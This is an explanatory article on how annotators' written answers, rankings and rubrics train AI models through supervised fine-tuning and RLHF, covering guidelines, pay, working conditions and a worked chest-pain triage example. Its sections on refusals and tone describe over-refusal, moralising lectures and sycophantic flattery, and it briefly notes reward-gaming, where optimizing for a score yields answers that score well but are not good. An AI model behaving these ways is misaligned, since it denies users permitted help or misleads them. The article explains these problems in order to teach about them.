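# Expert-written answers and preference rankings as training data for AI model behaviour

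## How written answers and rankings become training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that build assistants on such models pay people to write examples of good answers and to judge the answers the models produce. The companies use these examples and judgments to adjust how a model behaves, including what it refuses, what tone it takes and how closely it follows the developer's rules. The people who do this work are called labelers, raters or contractors in the literature. "Annotator" is the general word for all of them, whether freelance generalists or practising physicians.

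### Why a text predictor needs examples

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by training it to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it has only practised continuing text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

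The examples come from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The researchers gave it a few lines of code and asked what the list named C was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options but no answer. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote more story assignments like that one. Both outputs are reasonable guesses about how such a page would continue, because questions about code often appear above multiple-choice options, and writing assignments often appear in lists of other assignments.

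GPT-3 behaved better when users put a few worked examples before the request, but it still fell short of what they wanted. Web text contains good answers, bad answers and quizzes, and the pretraining objective doesn't indicate which of these the developer wants, so someone has to supply that information.

### The basic terms

A prompt is the message or conversation to which the model must reply. An ideal response, which research papers usually call a demonstration, is an answer that a person writes to show what the model should have said. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on such answers. It works like pretraining but uses a far smaller, deliberately chosen set of texts. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make each token of the written answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.

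In a ranking, a person orders several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with two answers and a label for the better one. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six.

Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a single number for each answer. They train it until the answer that people preferred tends to receive the higher score, and it can then score answers that no person has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is necessary because a training run of this kind needs scores for hundreds of thousands of new answers, far more than a team of people could judge in time.

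### The InstructGPT pipeline

OpenAI combined these parts in its 2022 InstructGPT models, in an order that later work followed. Researchers had already developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the full range of tasks that customers gave a language model.

The InstructGPT researchers first needed prompts. People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so there were few real ones to collect, and the researchers asked annotators to write the first batch. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several example questions and answers attached, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Later prompts came mostly from customers who tried early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page where a recurring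 notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal details. Over 96% of the data was in English.

Three datasets came out of this, one for each step. Ouyang and colleagues give their sizes in the appendices.

| Step | Training prompts | From annotators | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
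| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first step, annotators wrote ideal responses and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The count of 11,295 somewhat overstates how much annotators wrote, because when an annotator had written one instruction with several examples, the researchers made several training items from it by drawing different sets of those examples. Half of the responses to annotators' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer, so a typical ideal response in 2022 was a sentence or two.

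For the second step, the fine-tuned model produced several outputs for each prompt and an annotator ranked them. This yielded roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model began to memorise its data after a single pass. They fixed this by feeding it all the pairs from one prompt at once. To limit costs, they had only one person judge most comparisons, so most labels in the dataset record one person's opinion.

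The third step was automated. The model answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model slightly towards higher scores. The researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model of step one, because optimizing only for the score can produce answers that score well but are not good. They also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because without it the models had become worse at standard language tests.

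Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new rankings of the improved model's outputs. For InstructGPT, most of the rankings still compared outputs from the models fine-tuned in the first step. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and this result made the method famous.

### General contractors and domain experts

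OpenAI hired about 40 people for this work through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It chose them with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the final choice was subjective.

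A test like this selects careful people who see things much as the researchers do, but it does not measure knowledge of medicine, law or chemistry. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, more than a third had a master's, and none had a doctorate. The instructions generally told annotators to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. According to the paper, the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and the researchers who instructed them. The paper does not claim that the procedure captures human values at large.

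OpenAI's slightly earlier WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering, drew on a similar workforce. According to *WebGPT* (2021), 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI produced the data, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. Each completed a paid trial of a few hours. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so even a large dataset can depend heavily on a few people.

A contractor without specialist training can tell whether a reply is clear, polite and responsive to the question. But judging an answer about whether a chest pain can wait until Monday mainly requires a physician's knowledge. Developers have therefore sought domain experts, people whose training or professional practice qualifies them to judge the substance of an answer. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and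 social workers and places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* also describes lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers.

No one enforces a definition of "expert", so its meaning needs checking in each paper. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, and a median of 10, to judge legal work, and let them skip tasks outside their field. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes its material as expert-written, but its experts are people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. They pick subjects they are familiar with but do not specialise in. Both uses of the word are defensible, but readers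 will overrate the *ResearchRubrics* data if they assume its experts are specialists like the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

### An answer, a comparison or a list of criteria

An annotator can write an answer, say which of several existing answers is best, or list the criteria a good answer must meet. A weighted list of such criteria is called a rubric.

Written answers take the most time per item and provide the most information. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI paper, reports how long annotators spent on short passages from books. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary another 4, and comparing two summaries 1.5. Because annotators can make several comparisons after one reading, each comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice, against 6.5 for a written summary, including reading time. The paper also notes that a comparison conveys less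 than one bit of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A written summary may convey thousands of bits, because the annotator chooses every word.

The ratio of writing time to comparison time depends on the task. For WebGPT, writing an answer took around 15 minutes and a comparison still took around 10, presumably because the judge had to check claims against web sources. Writing takes much longer when the answer is a complete piece of professional work. The tasks in the core set of *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of real work assignments for testing models, take a professional five hours at the median and nine and a half on average, with the longest taking a hundred. They are test items rather than training data, but an expert writing ideal responses of that kind for training would need a comparable amount of time.

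With a rubric, experts do most of the work before any reply is graded. The professionals who wrote rubrics for *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had to break a perfect answer into separate statements, each covering one point and each either true or false of a given reply. They gave every statement a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, with 8 or more for points without which the answer would fail. Good rubrics also include things the user never asked for. For example, Sharma and colleagues say an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or cost. In their own project, one person drafted each rubric, a second sent back comments and a third made a final check. The project took over 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or roughly 28 hours per prompt, including the time spent inventing the prompts.

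Applying a finished rubric also takes time. The lawyers recruited by Yang and colleagues used both systems and took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one piece of work against a rubric, compared with 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces. Yang and colleagues warn that choosing may be faster partly because lawyers take shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. The argument for spending the extra time on rubrics is that, once written, they can be used to score any number of new answers, by hand or by machine, and a low score can be traced to a particular criterion. A comparison records which draft a lawyer preferred but not why. But the reason may be something the lawyer recognises on sight and could not have listed beforehand.

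### The pipeline by 2026

Training still broadly follows the three steps of 2022, but some of the methods have changed and people no longer supply all of the training signal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model makes many of the comparisons using a written list of principles, so human opinion enters through the text of those principles.

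Models now also write preference data and rubrics. For the sports and health model in *Keepace.ai* (2026), several models write candidate answers to each prompt, and rubric scores determine which answer in a pair is preferred and which is rejected. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to draft 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from existing reference answers in medicine and science, then used the resulting scores directly as the reward. Machine-written rubrics tend to be long. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the experts' rubrics average 14.7 criteria and those from the automatic system in *Rubricon* (2026) average 23.4, though length alone is not evidence of quality.

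Experts still contribute to such schemes, though often at a different stage and with less work. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rephrase search queries. Experts graded about 100 examples once and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, checked the resulting scores against the experts' grades, and had a second model apply the criteria throughout training. Much of the work on model-written rubrics goes further and assumes that a rubric a model derives from a reference answer is about as informative as one an expert writes. Yang and colleagues regard that as unsettled for fields such as law, where practitioners dispute the reference answers.

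## What annotators are told to do, and how they say the work goes

Before an expert writes or grades an answer, the developer has to explain what a good answer is. Its written behaviour rules state what the model should and should not do. Annotation guidelines turn those rules into steps, definitions and examples that a person can apply to each answer. Contractors usually work under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders know the guidelines mainly from the few that companies have published, and the daily work mainly from contractors who talk to journalists. The reporter Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 such contractors, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

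### From behaviour rules to annotation guidelines

The InstructGPT researchers published excerpts from their guidelines, which asked annotators to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly phrased, and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer rejects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, and replying that the matter is unclear counts as misleading. A harmless answer does not cause damage to people, property, the environment or institutions, and does not give bad real-world advice.

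These aims often conflict. The researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when judging the finished models. Annotators could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, medicine or law. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the user, or marked a tie if that was unclear. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested that annotators ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

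Suppose a user wants a week of hiking planned. One answer is a full itinerary with a bus time that is wrong by a few minutes, and the other is an accurate but vague list of regions. Under the evaluation instructions, annotators should prefer the itinerary. If the user instead wants to contest an eviction, and the fuller answer gives a filing deadline that is wrong by a day, they should prefer the vague answer because the subject is legal advice. The training instructions put helpfulness first, so an annotator following them could reasonably have picked the fuller answer in both cases.

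A label that marks one answer as better is hard to interpret without the guidelines behind it. Some of the training labels for InstructGPT may have favoured the less cautious answer, and the annotators' good opinion of the finished models does not show that annotators rewarded caution during training. Anyone who merges old preference data with new faces the same problem.

Data companies write guidelines too. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template for clients, has annotators rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, which resembles OpenAI's order for training. Each annotator receives topics in their own field, writes a clear, open-ended prompt, and ranks the responses. They then explain the ranking in writing, including any trade-off, such as choosing an accurate answer that could do some harm over a safer one with mistakes. Reviewers can use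 these explanations to find annotators who have misunderstood the criteria.

OpenAI called ChatGPT's annotators reviewers. In a February 2023 post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide*, it explained that it did not write detailed instructions for every input because it could not predict them all. Instead, it described a few categories, and reviewers rated possible outputs for a range of examples. The model then generalised from their ratings. OpenAI released a snapshot of the guidelines with the post. According to Fortune (2023), the snapshot dated from July 2022, and OpenAI had updated the guidelines that December, shortly after it released ChatGPT.

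OpenAI's current behaviour rules grew partly out of this kind of material. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) took parts of its text from the company's earlier RLHF documentation. OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use the draft as guidelines for creating RLHF data, but had not yet used it that way when it was published. The company was also developing methods for models to learn from the text directly, which would leave annotators with less of it to turn into training data.

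By March 2026, OpenAI described a wider purpose for the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the intended readers as OpenAI's employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, and annotators are no longer included. It also explains that the Model Spec leaves out many internal policy distinctions and the details of training. Annotators who work on current models therefore probably use more detailed guidelines that OpenAI has not published.

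The *Model Spec* shows what usable guidelines require. OpenAI considers a rule good if one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether that answer follows the rule, with some room for judgment in borderline cases. "Be honest" fails this standard because it does not specify what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. OpenAI therefore adds short examples, usually a difficult prompt with one answer that complies and one that does not. These have the same form as preference pairs, and they also demonstrate the style the company wants, which is hard to describe in prose.

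### Refusals

For a risky request, an annotator can consider whether the model should refuse outright, help only with the safe part, or offer a safer alternative that serves the same legitimate purpose. If a user asks what happens when bleach is mixed with other cleaning products, a good answer would probably name the combinations that give off toxic gas and explain how to air the room, without describing how to produce the gas in quantity. A flat refusal would deny the user a safety warning and would be an example of over-refusal, which means declining a request that the behaviour rules allow.

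The InstructGPT training instructions made refusals hard to reward because they put helpfulness first and defined it as following the user's intention. An annotator who followed them literally would rank a dangerous answer that did what the user asked above a polite refusal. Mercor's template has the same weakness. The InstructGPT researchers knew about the problem and wrote that they were exploring refusals as a way to put truth and safety first. They also warned that a model might generalise too far and refuse innocuous instructions. They thought developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses at the time of use, because different applications carry different risks.

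Annotators also appear to have had little practice with sensitive requests, especially in writing ideal responses to them. They tagged 0.9% of the training prompts for written answers as sensitive, and 6.9% of the prompts for rankings. These tags are incomplete because the researchers changed the list of tags during the project.

The ChatGPT guidelines gave reviewers more guidance. One sample instruction in OpenAI's post says that the model should not complete requests for illegal content. The snapshot also prohibited content that promotes hatred of a protected group or glorifies violence. The guidelines allowed a good deal on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights, however. Fortune reported that ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels. If a user wanted an argument for genocide or terrorist attacks, it was to describe the arguments of historical people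 and movements without making the case in its own voice. Reviewers therefore had to check whether an answer described an argument or made it, as well as what the answer was about, because a history essay and a piece of advocacy can contain nearly the same sentences.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which apply only until someone legitimately asks for something else. Most hard rules are prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risk, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. The October 2025 edition opens with red lines, including a commitment that OpenAI's models should never facilitate acts of violence.

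In OpenAI's example of a violation outside the hard rules, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer begins the plan, while the violating answer first tells the user to address the ethics of the business. An annotator checking only for refusals would pass the second answer, but it fails under OpenAI's rules because it lectures a user who asked for lawful help.

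### Tone

On tone, the InstructGPT guidelines mostly required annotators to favour clear language, mark down long or rambling answers, and expect the model to treat people with kindness and respect. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this judging to editorial work, since the annotator decides whether a text is clear and accurate. Someone who edits for a living would probably need few instructions for that part of the job.

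Warmth is harder to specify, because OpenAI wants its models to be warm but also forbids them to lie. Under the *Model Spec*, the model should observe ordinary politeness but avoid white lies that would amount to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a user shares a weak short story and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. An annotator comparing two replies would have to accept kind phrasing but not a false verdict, which takes some discipline because the flattering reply may be more pleasant to read.

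The right tone also depends on the occasion, and some projects are almost entirely about tone. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity told Dzieza that he had taught voice models to respond with the appropriate amount of feeling. A user whose dog has died needs a different voice from one who wants a travel itinerary. Another contractor rated the tone of what seemed to be real conversations, many of them from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A reply that sounds friendly to a native speaker might be too idiomatic for these users, so the annotator has to judge the tone on their behalf.

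Users can also change the default. OpenAI lets them change tone and style implicitly, so a user who writes in slang may get a more casual reply. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them. If a user asks for a "roast", the model should generally write the insults, even though a lower-ranking rule prohibits abuse. An annotator who judged the reply without reading the request would mark it wrong.

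### Which rule governs a borderline request

The roast is a simple case of a wider problem, which is that instructions come from several parties at once. OpenAI sets general rules, a business that builds on the model adds its own, and the user asks for something. OpenAI resolves conflicts through what it calls the chain of command, which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. The model should follow the higher level in both letter and spirit. Before judging an answer against such a scheme, an annotator has to work out who gave each instruction, whether a higher rule forbids it, and whether it concerns a default that this person may change.

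Suppose a cookery site tells its assistant to discuss only food, and a user asks for help with a tax form. If the site's instruction is binding, the better answer declines the tax question and perhaps suggests where to go. A conscientious annotator who saw only the user's message would wrongly prefer a full and correct answer about tax, so the task needs to show the site's instruction too.

For cases that no ranking of rules settles, OpenAI lists considerations for the model to weigh. For instance, a model acting on a user's computer should prefer reversible steps and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, while still finishing the job quickly. Two annotators who accept every item on such a list can still weigh the items differently.

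DeepMind, Google DeepMind's predecessor, split good behaviour into short rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. One rule, for example, was against threatening people. Annotators tried to lure the model into breaking a given rule and then judged whether it had. Their judgements show which rule the model broke, but annotators who examine one rule at a time do not have to decide what should happen when two rules conflict, as they often do in hard cases.

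InstructGPT's researchers used a similarly narrow task to test for toxic language. Annotators scored each output's toxicity from 0 to 2, and separately scored whether it was more or less toxic than they expected from the opening text. The second score kept them from penalizing the model for an offensive opening someone else had written. A third score, from 1 to 7, measured whether the output was a plausible continuation, so a bland, irrelevant sentence could not score well on all three.

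### Checking the annotators' work

Quality control begins before the paid work, with a qualification test such as the sample tasks given to InstructGPT's candidates. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor's applicants instead submit an application and are interviewed by an AI system that tailors its questions to their field, and Mercor's staff then review the interview. Mercor has publicly claimed to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, Bianet reports, and the automated interviewers on such platforms also register filler words, pacing and speed of speech. An interview can show whether someone knows tax law, but it is a weaker test of whether they will apply a long guideline consistently, and fluent speech has little to do with either.

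During a project, managers can mix in gold items, which are tasks whose correct answers they have already settled, without telling annotators which tasks these are. Annotators who score low on them are retrained or removed. Short tests are noisy. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 75%, a person who judges only 65% of such items correctly will still pass about one time in four by luck. Gold items also work best for clear cases. On a contested question, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the gold answer, so managers cannot use it to tell a well-informed dissenter from a careless annotator.

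A second review catches other errors. A colleague reads the finished work and corrects it or sends it back, as in the three-person chain that Sharma and colleagues used for their rubrics. Alternatively, two people can judge the same item independently, which costs more but keeps the second person from simply accepting the first one's view. If they disagree, an adjudicator, usually someone more senior, decides. The final dataset then contains one label and doesn't show that competent people disagreed, unless the project also stores the original votes. Most InstructGPT comparisons, however, had only one annotator's vote.

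### Pay by field

Pay for this work varies enormously. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised rates, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint added some unusual occupations. Al Bayan's Arabic article *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which draws on the New York Times, gives rates at the top of the market. Infobae gives rates at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, whose advertisements Julián Posada of Yale compared across countries.

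| Work | Platform | Hourly rate in US dollars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry expert | Mercor | up to 350 | Al Bayan |
| Physicians | Mercor | 110 to 250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance experts | Mercor | 60 to 180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | Mercor | 60 to 150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets | Mercor | up to 150 | Mint |
| Management consultants, investment bankers | Surge AI | 300 to 500 | Al Bayan |
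| Chemists with advanced degrees | Alignerr | up to 200 | Al Bayan |
| Physicians in the United States | Outlier | up to 180 | Infobae |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania | Outlier | up to 12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines | Outlier | up to 7.50 | Infobae |

Most of these are advertised rates, and many are maximums. Dagens PS reports that, according to Mercor's own compilation of salary data, AI trainers earn $31 an hour on average and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Pay for the same qualification can also vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertised $24.

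A high hourly rate does not guarantee much work. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At the average rate Mercor has given, roughly $105 to $111 an hour, that is little more than an hour of work per contractor per day. The hours must be very unevenly distributed. Fortune reports that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

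The work suits some annotators well. The physician Arshom Foroutan said that his Mercor rate matched his pay as a doctor, and Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who takes on training work in slow months, told the Wall Street Journal that she found the work rewarding.

### One contractor's account

Katya (a pseudonym) had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing before she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. She told Dzieza that an AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She signed the contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

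Katya joined a project that already had hundreds of workers. They wrote a prompt that a user might send, then the ideal response, and then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. A set took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Katya enjoyed the work. Managers referred to the AI company only as "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training or for what purpose.

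Someone who writes the criteria straight after the answer may list the features of that answer and miss other good ways of responding. A model trained on those criteria would then lose points for a good reply that took another approach. Other contractors described the reverse order, in which one person writes the criteria and another writes an answer to meet them. Some also wrote out every step of reasoning behind an answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, for models to imitate.

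The project paused two days after Katya started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her the work on conversations with English learners, with an introductory call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. A later project resembled the first but paid $8 an hour less. It also required her to find prompts that the model failed on, with no extra time to do it.

### Complaints that bear on the data

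Katya's later project was typical. Nearly every contractor Dzieza interviewed reported that demands rose while the time allowed and the pay fell. A retail expert whose task was to write prompts that a model would fail had her target time cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At another platform, a communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria said the client sharply cut the time for each task and that she received no pay for assignments that ran over. Chris, who had worked in reality television, switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions to appear faster.

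Shorter time limits could damage the data, because an annotator in a hurry may skip a source, miss an error in the middle of a long answer, or take a shortcut such as preferring the longer text. The damage would be worst where a correct judgment depends on checking, as with a drug dose or a question about chest pain. Chris's habit could also mislead managers, who would see the shorter times in their records and conclude that the new targets were realistic.

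Poor guidance may matter as much as pay, though it gets less attention. Victoria said that team leaders rarely answered questions about shifting guidelines and faulty tasks. Chris said a manager answered a careful question with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use his judgment. If the guidelines change halfway through a batch and half the annotators miss the message, the batch will contain labels made under two sets of rules, even if everyone worked carefully. Annotators who expect to be dismissed for asking questions will guess instead, which makes the inconsistency harder to discover.

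Sudden cancellations harm workers first. Deniz, a consultant for Yandex, told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that a two-year project was over. In another case, Mercor closed a project that paid people $21 an hour to tag videos for Meta, then invited the same people to do what proved to be the same job for $16. Industry insiders traced the stops and starts to the way AI companies buy data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders a batch of data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists, delivers the batch and pauses the project while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then want slightly different data that takes longer to produce than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or asks annotators to work faster. Each restart can also replace annotators who had learned the guidelines with people who have not.

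Contractors also describe work that had little to do with their skills. Katie Williams applied for a job advertised as video editing and has since written captions for clips and rated generated videos, according to Mint. The designer Lindsay ended up on the Meta tagging project. Such assignments waste expertise but don't necessarily harm the data, since a designer can describe a video well. The data would suffer if a lawyer approved a medical answer, or an oncologist approved one on paediatrics. A rule to skip such tasks, like the one for InstructGPT, helps only if annotators lose nothing by skipping. Katya said that colleagues jumped on new tasks "like piranhas", and people who compete for every task have a reason to keep ones they should skip.

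The companies' complaint that some contractors use AI to do the work bears most directly on the data. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Data companies forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza they constantly struggle to screen it out. When the retail expert's target time fell, she switched off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to write prompts that they could not answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompts sounded artificial and rewrite them to seem more human.

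The harm done when annotators secretly use chatbots depends on the task. A prompt meant to defeat a model still has some value if the model fails on it, whoever wrote it. A secretly generated ideal response is worse, because supervised fine-tuning would then teach one model to imitate another while the developer believed it was paying for a professional's judgment. A secretly generated ranking has the same problem and is harder for a reviewer to detect. Developers also use models openly to write rubrics and compare answers, and they can test that output against human work. But if the supposedly human work also came from a chatbot, close agreement between the two would not show that the model matches human judgment.

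### How common the problems are, and what the companies reply

Press accounts cannot show how common these practices are. Journalists find contractors through forums, personal contacts and complaints, and most of the people Dzieza interviewed insisted on pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with a grievance have more reason to talk, but confidentiality agreements keep many others from talking, so press accounts could either overstate or understate the problems. Thirty interviews can establish that a practice exists at a company with 30,000 contractors, but not whether it affects 1% of the data or 20%.

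The closest thing to a systematic study of US annotators is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. It has sections on waiting for work, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure, which also come up often in the press interviews. Both groups campaign for these workers, and the report is mainly about how they live and work. Bianet describes a European project led from Utrecht University that links unpredictable task supply to distress and burnout, but its participants are mostly low-paid crowdworkers doing simpler tasks. The 19 annotators who answered the InstructGPT survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. They were answering a small research team they dealt with directly, years before vendors began recruiting professionals by the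 tens of thousands. To measure how working conditions affect the data, a study would have to sample annotators across vendors and have independent experts audit their work.

The companies dispute much of the criticism. Mercor's spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that its contracts are for project work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Mercor says it uses tracking software to confirm that contractors are working the hours they bill and are not using AI. It has not published how often it catches violations.

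Part of the dispute is now in court. Scale AI and several co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but they deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. A separate suit in Texas accuses Mercor of misclassifying lawyers, physicians and engineers as contractors and of deducting hours before it paid them. These cases concern what the companies owe their workers, so even a full victory for the workers wouldn't establish how many of their answers and rankings were good.

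## A medical triage question worked through

A 58-year-old man writes to a chatbot on a British health website. He has had pressure in his chest and a heavy left arm for half an hour, and he asks whether he should take an antacid and wait for it to pass. This example is invented, and no physician wrote the replies that follow. Their medical content comes from public guidance, mainly from Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

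According to the NHS's *Heart attack* page, last reviewed in March 2026, anyone whose chest pain feels tight or squeezing, or spreads to the arms, should call 999 for an ambulance. The NHS's *Chest pain* page gives the same advice for sudden discomfort that does not go away, and notes that it can feel like pressure, burning or indigestion. The man therefore cannot tell from the feeling alone that he needs an antacid.

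Half an hour also exceeds the published limits. The American Heart Association's *Warning Signs of a Heart Attack* describes discomfort that lasts more than a few minutes, or goes away and returns. *Chest Pain*, from the New Zealand ambulance service St John, sets the limit at 10 minutes, and a hospital trust's June 2026 copy of the NHS's *Chest Pain* advice sets it at 15.

### The guidelines and the ideal response

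The developer's annotation guidelines for messages like this one might include the following short extract, which is also constructed:

1. If the message describes a possible emergency, open with the emergency instruction.
2. Tell the user what to do until help arrives.
3. Ask at most one question, and only if the answer would change what the user does next. Never make the emergency call wait for it.
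4. Explain what the symptoms could mean, but do not diagnose or rule anything out.
5. Keep the tone calm and kind, in words a frightened person can follow.
6. When ranking, judge first whether the answer leads to safe action, then how easily the user can find and follow the instruction, then tone.

Published behaviour rules clearly support the first of these. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk. By default this applies whatever the business running the service has instructed, so even an assistant restricted to recipes should do it.

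The rule on tone has less support. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The company argued that style should adapt to the preferences each user reveals through feedback and context. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the revision also cut material on kindness and loving humanity, and that this material was about more than style. A man with chest pressure has expressed no preference about style, so the guideline writers must work out what he needs.

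A physician who followed the extract might write this ideal response:

> Please call 999 now and ask for an ambulance. Chest pressure and a heavy arm could be signs of a heart attack, so don't take an antacid and wait, and don't drive yourself to hospital. Sit on the floor with your knees bent and your back supported, or on a chair if that's easier. If you aren't allergic to aspirin and have some within reach, chew 300 mg while you wait. The person who answers your call will tell you what else to do. You were right to ask, and please don't worry about wasting anyone's time.

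The reply puts the call first because the man may read only one line. It then rules out the plan he proposed, which a general warning about heart attacks might not do.

The advice against driving comes from the NHS, and the American Heart Association gives some of the reasons. An ambulance crew can begin treatment on arrival, and people with chest pain who come by ambulance may get faster treatment at the hospital. Mayo Clinic's *Heart attack symptoms* allows people to drive themselves only if they have no other way to get to the hospital, so a user whom no ambulance can reach would need different advice.

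The reply includes a question about aspirin allergy because the answer changes what the man should do next. A cardiologist would eventually want to know about smoking, blood pressure and family history, but none of those answers would change the instruction to call. The reply also covers both possible answers to its question, so he can act without replying first.

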